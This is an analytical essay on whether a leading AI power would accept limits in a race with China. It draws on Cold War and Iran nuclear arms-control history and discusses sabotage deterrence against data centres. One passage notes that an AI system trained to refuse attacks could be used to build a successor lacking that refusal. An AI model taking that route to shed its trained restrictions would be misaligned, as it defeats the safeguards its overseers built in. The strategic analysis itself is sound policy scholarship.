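Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade. They held out for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the final text of 1968 promised it. Stafford and Trager cite one historian who disputes that Washington meant this as a trade. But the countries that agreed not to build the bomb clearly wanted something in return, and they got it partly because some of them were close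 to being able to build one.

However, peaceful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. It would be at least as hard to find AI discoveries that benefit a follower without helping it catch up. Safety methods look like the best candidates, but even these may be hard to share. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) describes a mixed record of countries helping others secure their nuclear weapons, even though an accidental explosion anywhere would have threatened everyone.

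### Would a leader ever let its rival catch up?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two companies in which the leader may stop and wait. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Until the follower catches up, the danger depends only on the leader's AI, so the leader can limit the danger by itself.

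Under the strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. The follower races throughout. If two companies are level and not too far ahead of safety research, they pause together and then advance at the pace of that research.

Suppose the profits of two evenly matched companies grow by 20 per cent a year if both race, and by 10 per cent if both keep to the pace of safety research. Pacing lowers their growth by ten percentage points, so they prefer it only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 10 per cent a year. Above that level, both pacing and racing may be stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only at even higher risks.

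In this model, a company that loses its lead loses profits but stays in business. A state that feared conquest would be much less willing to wait. Fudenberg and Koh's result therefore applies best to a leader that doubts a decisive advantage is possible, or that would be about as safe with an equal rival as with a weaker one. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

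*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A weak or only moderately hostile follower holds back from doing so unless it catches up, but a capable and very hostile one may take the risk while still behind. A narrow lead should therefore make the leader more willing to sign, because it might lose and because the race is more dangerous, but it also gives the follower hope of winning.

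### Is the American lead too large or too small?

Scher and colleagues guess that the United States leads China by six months, and Gan assumes the same lead in a model. Neither figure is a measurement, so neither has a margin of error.

Anyone measuring the lead would also have to specify which kind. Gan separates the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In Gan's example, a calendar lag of six months gives a catch-up time of 12 months. Comparing published models would show only the calendar lag, and only for products companies had chosen to release.

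Stafford and Trager measure the lead in discoveries, so even an exact figure in months wouldn't show whether the gap was the right size for a deal. A six-month lead is two discoveries if an important one comes every three months, but six if AI speeds up research so that one comes every month. A leader that would have bargained before the acceleration might then refuse.

Decision-makers' beliefs about the gap are a little clearer. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, says that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that most reports on Chinese officials suggest they see a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and don't expect to fall decisively behind. If so, these beliefs make a deal less likely, because the Americans think they can win without one and the Chinese don't think they are losing badly enough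 to need one.

### What could the follower do to stop the leader?

A follower that can't win the race may still be able to stop the leader from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also recommend this standoff, because they think the fear of sabotage would stop anyone from seeking a monopoly.

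Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks China's options as the follower by severity. The mildest is a cyberattack on training runs or data centres. Next is sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying American criminals to cut cables or damage power connections. More severely, China could assassinate leading researchers, fire missiles at data centres and the power grid, or use small nuclear weapons against the same targets. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks the options become much less likely as they become more severe.

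He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it attacks, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage works as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, and a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States carries on, which could lead to a major war.

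The threat could change the leader's choice even if it often failed. In the earlier example based on Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning preferred to race, because racing was worth 1.08 and a perfectly safe limit was worth 1. On Delaney's figures, the chance of a serious attack is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). If an attack would halve the leader's chance of winning, that risk would lower its overall chance to 63 per cent and the value of racing to 0.85. Even a 15 per cent chance of attack would make the limit about as good as racing, before counting the damage from the attack or any war that followed.

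Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat is believable, because they think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to sabotage, although he accepts that the leader could move it underground or spread training over many sites. The follower also has an advantage if it acts covertly. According to the editors' summary of his chapter in the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller warns that threats of retaliation deter poorly when the victim can't tell who attacked.

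A follower must also know when to act. Mazarr thinks intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Delaney is more optimistic about how well Chinese spying would work, and expects rapid AI progress to last months or years, long enough for China to notice. But he accepts that spies are better at tracking what has happened than at predicting its effects. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might notice each advance without recognizing the danger.

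It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. The leader could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, without crossing an obvious line. Delaney answers that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would presumably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. China could also begin with small attacks to show where its limits were. The aircraft comparison makes MAIM look somewhat stronger than it is, because everyone can see an aircraft cross a border, whereas experts may disagree about whether a training run matters.

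Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would have to be ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. A leader that could finish before the attack came would therefore have a reason to hurry.

Sabotage therefore looks more promising as a way to get the leader to negotiate than as a permanent arrangement. Delaney similarly thinks a standoff could last for years only if each side could verify what the other was doing.

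The leader's preparations may show which course it favours. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should build data centres far from cities and military sites, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. Delaney also suggests that anyone who prefers to race should harden data centres and prepare to move them underground. But hardening is an imperfect sign of intentions, because a leader might only want to keep out thieves and terrorists.

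### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear-armed follower could still threaten the leader's cities even if it lost its data centres. Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains why shifts in power cause wars, argues in the Perry World House collection that AI is unlikely to remove this threat. To do so, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed the follower's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

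A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the attack took 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, all of them would work only about 37 per cent of the time, though a real attack could survive some failures. Fearon adds that the leader couldn't reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. The leader needs that estimate to calculate whether a first strike is worthwhile, and the choice between racing and signing began with that calculation.

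The follower could also make the attack harder. It could add decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks and choose some of its moves at random. If the leader's missile defences became too good, the follower could deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them into the leader's cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

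A much larger economy would not remove the danger of nuclear retaliation either. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

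Fearon's countermeasures take time, so a leader with very fast AI research might still defeat the follower's existing submarines and missiles before the follower had any countermeasures in place. Delaney describes how a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research, and how the leader could use that lead to hold back its rivals' AI while it built up its economy and then its armed forces. But new weapons also take time to build, as Fearon points out, so the leader's factories would have to be almost as fast as its research.

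A leader might also win without threatening the follower's survival. It could repeatedly disable the follower's data centres, take most of the world's new industries and weaken the follower's alliances, while keeping each step too small to seem worth a nuclear war. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons help a state resist coercion over its vital interests, but a government might decide too late that its AI industry was one of them. This route to dominance seems more plausible than a perfect first strike, although the follower could respond with sabotage.

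Fearon also acknowledges that he has no answer to some imagined powers of superintelligence, such as reliable control over the minds of enemy leaders. Nobody can rule these powers out, but they give a leader in AI little basis for planning.

A nuclear-armed follower would probably keep some power to retaliate for years after the leader pulled ahead. Fearon expects the worst dangers to come instead from AI helping terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons or turn societies against themselves. He thinks the United States and China might share an interest in stopping such capabilities from spreading, but that AI's peaceful uses would make the spread very hard to stop. A leader that agreed with him might accept a narrow limit on dangerous capabilities but see little need to cap its own military AI.

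Mueller warns that the follower might attack because it wrongly believes its deterrent is at risk. The leader would then suffer some of the harm that comes from seeking a decisive advantage, without any prospect of getting one.

### Could the leader make its restraint believable?

A leader that wanted to avoid an attack without limiting its AI could try to show that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to destroy the follower's independence. Patell and Guest examine several ways to do this and find that spending money to show good faith doesn't work. Suppose the leader would lose 30 in a preventive war, and that an aggressive leader would gain 100 by exploiting a decisive advantage, while a restrained leader would gain nothing. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 for a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because it also expects to gain the 100 later,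 so the payment doesn't show the follower which kind of leader it faces.

A penalty for breaking the promise is better, because a leader that keeps its word never suffers it. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 100. Damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to be that great a loss, so Patell and Guest consider a deposit. The leader could keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked. But a leader made rich by AI might not mind losing the chips, or might take them back by force. To take them back, it would have to overpower the host and the follower at the same time, which is harder than overpowering the follower alone.

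The leader's strongest assurance would be to make itself unable to attack the follower. One way is to build weapons that fire only in response to aggression or switch themselves off inside the follower's territory. These would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and both sides would have reason to look for ways to fool the sensors. Another way is to train AI systems to refuse to take part in an attack, as Delaney also suggests. But even if the leader couldn't train the refusal away, it could use one system to build a successor that lacked it. A restriction that carried over to every later system might prevent this, but it would also make mistakes in the AI's goals harder to correct.

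Patell and Guest would therefore combine weaker measures that are available sooner. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike and earlier notice of covert operations. These laws would have to be tighter than present ones, since the Trump administration held that it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Another risk is that new rules for AI-designed weapons would convince the follower that such weapons were close.

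Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, and make their societies harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and to be much better at some tasks than others, so that no single breakthrough gives anyone control. If he is right, the two sides have time to adjust and less need for a treaty to prevent a decisive advantage. His plan offers much less protection if progress jumps suddenly.

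Mazarr also recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, which would make a limit harder to verify. If a follower saw the leader doing this while the leader's AI improved, it couldn't easily tell whether the leader was preparing to survive an attack or to win the race.

Promises and defences appeal to the leader because it can keep developing its AI. But they also make racing safer, which weakens its reasons to sign a limit. In the example with a 15 per cent chance of attack, any further reassurance would make racing the better choice again. Promises of restraint would do more to support a limit if they were part of the treaty itself, where they could cover the power that the leader kept after signing.

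### What would the follower ask for?

A leader that stopped alone would let the follower catch up and perhaps pass it, so it needs the follower to sign a treaty too. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably also agree to limit its own AI if the United States slowed down. A less frightened China might see the same treaty as an attempt to keep it in second place.

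The follower would probably want a share of the benefits, as the countries without nuclear weapons did in the 1960s. The leader would give up less by offering access to older AI models, or to civilian uses of its best ones, than by handing over its latest methods. But access that the leader could switch off wouldn't preserve the follower's ability to race, which Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on. The follower would therefore prefer knowledge that it could keep.

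The follower would also want protection in case the deal failed. That could include a promise of independence, inspections of the leader's data centres and the freedom to improve its own nuclear forces. Improving those forces might suit both sides, because a more secure deterrent would make the follower less afraid of a secret American breakthrough, and so less likely to attack over a false alarm. American leaders might still find it hard to accept a larger Chinese arsenal in a treaty meant to reduce danger.

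The demand that the United States would find hardest to accept would be equal limits. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promised to give up their own weapons but set no date. China has its own AI industry and nuclear arsenal, so it could insist on more than that, such as the same cap on training for both countries. An equal cap would take away much of the United States' advantage. A deal like Stafford and Trager's would take away less, but China would have to accept that the United States would stay ahead and reach transformative AI first.

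## What did governments choose when the decisive advantage was nuclear?

In the first talks on limiting nuclear weapons, in 1946, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up once other countries had accepted controls. The Soviet Union rejected the deal, which would have kept it in second place, and wanted America to destroy its bombs first. Since then, American presidents have several times had to choose between seeking a decisive advantage and accepting partial limits. They considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes, limiting missile defences, and keeping an agreement that left Iran able to enrich uranium.

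### Why did the first plan for nuclear control fail?

The American offer began as a report that Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of a government power agency, produced in March 1946. Their advisers doubted that inspectors alone could police national programmes, because many of the same plants can serve both power stations and bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants, and to spread the plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own territory would warn its rivals, who could then seize others. The AI Futures Project's scheme for placing data centres abroad relies on similar reasoning.

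President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations that June. Baruch made it tougher by insisting on guaranteed punishment for violators, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases. He also insisted that the new authority have working controls everywhere, including in the Soviet Union, before the United States stopped making bombs, disposed of the ones it had and handed over its remaining knowledge. He set no date for these American steps. Truman agreed with him and wrote that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

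Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order, putting disarmament before international controls. Every state would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect. Governments would then pass laws to punish their own violators. Negotiators would work out the international controls later, and the veto would stay.

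Gromyko's plan would have left the United States with the risk of a secret Soviet bomb and no inspectors to look for it. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on its own bomb and open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs until they judged the controls complete. In 1947 Moscow offered inspections of nuclear plants but still wanted governments to own them, and Washington thought that made cheating too easy.

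Instead of making a deal, the United States could keep its nuclear monopoly and build on it. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up, which gave anyone who believed him a reason to wait for better terms. Many scientists expected it to take about five years.

Baruch forced a vote on 30 December 1946 and won it by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The result meant little without Soviet consent. Five days before the vote, physicists in Moscow had started up the first Soviet reactor, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

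Historians disagree about how much the terms of Baruch's plan mattered. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), portrays a ruler determined to have his own bomb. Others blame Baruch for making demands that Moscow was bound to refuse. The timing favours Holloway, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. Still, Washington never offered to stop making bombs while inspections began. Such an offer would have preserved the American monopoly for the time being and shown whether Moscow objected mainly to the sequence or to inspection itself. An American proposal to inspect Chinese data centres while American companies continued training would repeat Baruch's sequence, and Beijing would have little apparent reason to find it more acceptable.

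### Why didn't the stronger state attack?

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy the ability of any country outside its alliances to make atomic weapons. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman's government disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that officials widely discussed such ideas while the American lead was shrinking.

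In May 1949 a US military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that an attack on 70 Soviet cities with 133 atomic bombs would cause as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper by Truman's advisers, drew the same conclusion and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

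By 1954 the United States had hydrogen bombs and many more bombers, so the military objection to preventive war was weaker. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the country consider provoking a war with the Soviet Union before it had a large arsenal. Eisenhower had wondered the year before whether the country could afford to keep up deterrence indefinitely, but he asked his officers what they would do after winning such a war. He pictured starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government. That winter, his administration ruled out preventive war as a matter of official policy.

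Neither president had a workable arms limit he could accept instead of attacking. They relied on deterrence and alliances, and left the Soviet Union free to build as many weapons as it liked. So their restraint is poor evidence that a leader who won't attack will sign a treaty. An AI leader could also refuse to do either and keep racing.

China looked like an easier target in the early 1960s because it had no bomb to retaliate with and had fallen out with Moscow. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial limit, signing a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China refused to join, so the treaty did not slow its nuclear programme. While negotiators were finishing the text in Moscow, Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action, but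 Khrushchev showed no interest.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. He expected China to remain far weaker than the United States for a long time and its leaders to be cautious. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important plants. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather see China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. They remained willing to discuss joint action with the Soviet Union, which again declined. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

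William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed this history from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they thought was not ready. An attack on the suspected plutonium plant would have started a conflict without preventing the first bomb. An AI leader planning to disable a rival's projects would run the same risk if the rival had chips the leader hadn't located.

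The election of November 1964 makes the decision harder to interpret. Johnson was campaigning as a safer choice than Barry Goldwater, and bombing China that autumn would have undercut him. The planners' doubts would probably have been enough to rule out an attack anyway, but a president who wasn't running for election might have taken longer to decide.

### Which limits did the superpowers accept in 1972?

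A good missile defence would have given either superpower something close to a decisive advantage, even if it couldn't stop a full attack. If one side struck first and destroyed most of the other's missiles, its defences would only have had to stop the missiles that were left. When American leaders made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he was indignant, because he thought weapons that saved lives were the last thing anyone should ban, but his government changed its mind within a few years.

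Nixon and Brezhnev ended the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in May 1972 by signing two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend only two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. They reduced the limit to one area in 1974. The other agreement froze land-based missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and set separate ceilings for submarines.

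The two governments deliberately left an enormous risk in place. Each gave up trying to protect its own people so that the other would not fear losing its deterrent. They found this easier to accept because the defences barely worked, and an attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The American system had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie, and many people who lived near the planned sites didn't want them. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.

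Each side checked the other mostly by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and neither had to admit inspectors. This suited weapons that, as Coe and Vaynman pointed out, states can count from outside. Each side also had a long time to respond if the other started building a nationwide defence, because that needed huge radars that took years to build. American satellites spotted one in 1983 at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty forbade it. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years before admitting it and agreeing to take the radar down.

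The negotiators left out multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets. The United States was ahead in this technology and began deploying it in 1970. That year it proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, which Moscow wouldn't accept. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing, so that it could still catch up with the Americans. Satellites could count missiles but not the warheads on each one.

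Within about three years of signing, the Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads on missiles larger than the American ones, and American officials started to worry that a first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. Each country had more than twice as many strategic warheads in 1980 as in 1970. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with multiple-warhead missiles would be like. A limit on training compute could go wrong in the same way if the leader excluded algorithms from it because its own were better, since the follower would get better algorithms too.

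The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. It had no end date, but a signatory could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. In the public statement that Finke quotes, Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". He also pointed to the end of the Soviet Union, but he didn't accuse Russia of cheating.

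The treaty had become more of a burden because defence against a handful of North Korean missiles looked feasible, while defence against thousands of Soviet ones never had. Russia was also too weak to impose serious consequences on the United States for leaving. It withdrew from another arms treaty the day after the American withdrawal, and later developed weapons meant to get around American defences. The United States still can't stop a large Russian attack, so it gave up the limit without gaining a decisive advantage over Russia. The last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic arsenals, New START, has since expired. Russia had already suspended its participation and, as Finke notes, alleged that the United States was not complying.

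### What did the Iran deal leave in place?

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia and Britain to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, Iran could run 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for ten years, and had to put more than 13,000 others into storage supervised by the International Atomic Energy Agency. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, which is enough for a power station, or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The association, an American group that favours negotiated limits, strongly supported the deal.

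The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* puts Iran's "breakout time" (the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb) at two to three months before the deal and 12 months under it. Building the bomb itself would take longer. Inspectors visited often enough to notice a dash for a bomb near its beginning, so other governments would have had about a year to respond.

Iran kept its centrifuges, its scientists and its right to enrich uranium. The limits on centrifuges would have begun to relax in 2026, and those on enrichment would have ended around 2031. After that, Iran could have legally shortened its breakout time.

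President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. A White House statement said the deal had "at best" delayed Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons and had let Iran preserve its nuclear research. Trump (2018), in *Remarks by President Trump on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, argued that Iran could be close to a bomb in a short time "even if Iran fully complies". He also criticised the inspections, which gave inspectors no unqualified right to enter military sites. But his main objection was to the risk that remained even if Iran complied, which better inspections would not have addressed.

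The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, had told Congress that staying in the agreement was in the national interest. Congress required the president to certify the deal regularly, but Trump refused to do so in October 2017, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). By May 2018, he had replaced his secretary of state and national security adviser with critics of the agreement. The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2018) collected statements supporting withdrawal from the Republican leaders of both chambers.

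Trump restored sanctions rather than going straight to war, hoping they would force Iran into a much stricter agreement. Iran waited about a year, then began to exceed the limits. It enriched uranium to 4.5 per cent in July 2019, 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* (2022). Breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020, according to figures in the association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). President Biden tried to restore the deal but failed.

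Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Inspectors count 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so Iran had material for about ten if it enriched the uranium further. The 2015 deal allowed a stockpile containing at most 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of what one bomb needs.

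### Did force remove the capability?

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) says that the strikes set the programme back and stopped enrichment to near weapons-grade, but that key materials and technology survived. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

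The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The American case for war had alternated between changing the regime and ending the nuclear programme, according to The Indian Express' *US-Iran MoU*. The Arms Control Association says the new campaign did not fundamentally change the state of the programme. The advocacy site Common Dreams put the dead at 3,400 in Iran alone in *As Full MOU Text Revealed, Trump Justifies Ending War*. Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

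Washington then returned to a partial limit. In the June memorandum, published in full in *US releases official agreement with Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem), both sides ended military operations and gave themselves 60 days to reach a final deal. Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was and, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States would lift its naval blockade, waive oil sanctions and help to arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction. The two sides left future enrichment to later talks. Trump conceded at the time that it was "a little hard" to deny Iran what neighbouring states had.

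The parties soon disagreed about what they had agreed to. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA said within days that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after the agreement. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to the dispute over the strait.

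By early December 2026 the United States and Iran had no agreement, and there was no inspection of the bombed sites. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and tankers were hitting mines in the strait. India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* reports that Trump said on 1 December he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", and that Iran refused to discuss its nuclear programme until the war and the blockade ended. Qatar was still trying to restart talks.

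Trump has put off a decision on further action until January, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*. Democrats, who want to restrict money for the war, take control of both chambers of Congress that month after winning them in November. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) predicts that opposition in both parties will discourage escalation. But Trump has also spoken of bombing Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near the Natanz enrichment plant, and said it would take an hour. Cook (2026) notes in *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* that American forces did not attack the site in either earlier campaign.

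The United States now knows much less about Iran's programme than it did in 2018. The IAEA had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked in June 2025. The agency has never seen the plant and doesn't know exactly where it is. In November it reported regular traffic at the tunnels where it believes Iran stores its enriched uranium, and asked to count the material.

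Supporters of the American exit can fairly reply that the 2015 limits would have been loosening by now, and that Iran might have used its freedom to approach a bomb with a stronger economy. Nobody can rule that out. The strikes also stopped the most dangerous enrichment, at least at the sites that inspectors knew about. But after eight years of sanctions and two bombing campaigns, the enriched uranium is still unaccounted for, and any new deal will be harder to reach. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stockpile and give up enrichment. Araghchi, quoted in Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, asks what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later. His question describes the commitment problem from the weaker side, which the 2018 exit made worse.

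### What separates the limits that lasted from those that didn't?

The table shows whether each factor in a decision favoured a limit ("for") or the pursuit of something more decisive ("against"). In the row on preventive war, "for" means the factor favoured restraint. The scores are judgments, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

| Decision | Cost | Perceived risk | Verification | Domestic support |
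|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946: no deal | Against: America would lose its monopoly | Mixed: fear of an arms race, but hopes of a long lead | Against: no agreed inspections | Mixed: Congress wanted safeguards first |
| Preventive war, 1945–64: no attack | For: war looked ruinous or not worth the price | Mixed: great fear of Moscow, less of Beijing | No limit to check on the rival's weapons | For: little appetite for a surprise attack |
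| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972: accepted | For: the defences barely worked | For: neither side could escape retaliation | For: satellites could count launchers | For: 88 votes to 2 |
| ABM Treaty, 2002: abandoned | Against: it blocked defences that now looked useful | Against: less fear of Russia, more of small attackers | For: no dispute over Russian cheating | Mixed: the governing party wanted defences |
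| Iran deal, 2018: abandoned | Mixed: cheap to keep, but it gave up most of the sanctions | Against: Trump expected the danger to return | For: inspectors reported compliance | Against: the governing party opposed it |

Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although both agreements had good verification. Verification seems to matter more when governments decide whether to sign a limit than when a later government decides whether to stay in it. Both presidents could leave because they thought the United States could do better alone and expected the other side's response to be bearable. Nixon had no hope of doing better alone when he signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, because the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than the United States could add interceptors.

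The leader did not have to be right, either. Trump's belief that pressure would produce a better deal was enough for him to abandon the existing one. For AI, this means that a leader's confidence in gaining a decisive advantage predicts whether it will keep to limits better than the true odds do, so a new president could abandon a limit just because they are more confident than the last.

The table covers at most five decisions, which is too few to establish how much each factor matters, because four factors that are each either favourable or unfavourable can combine in 16 ways. The decisions also aren't independent, because the same country made all of them, and officials in 2018 had seen what happened in 2002. Knowing the outcome also makes it tempting to adjust the scores to fit.

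The choice of cases also affects how normal restraint looks. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and including those attacks would make restraint look less normal. Including North Korea would make it look more normal, at least at first. Bill Clinton's government drew up plans to bomb North Korea's reactor in 1994 but accepted a freeze instead. The freeze broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later. Single cases can still refute sweeping claims. The ABM Treaty shows that great powers can agree to stay vulnerable, and the exit from the Iran deal shows that a leader won't always keep a limit that it can verify.

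### How does AI differ from nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons earned their owners no money. The ABM Treaty saved both governments the expense of a defence they doubted, and the 2015 Iran deal cost American companies very little. A limit on AI, by contrast, would restrict a product that people are paying for. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) cites capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years that investors may have to finance. A strict cap on training would make much of that spending pointless. The closest nuclear parallel is uranium enrichment for power stations, which Iran refused to give up even under bombing.

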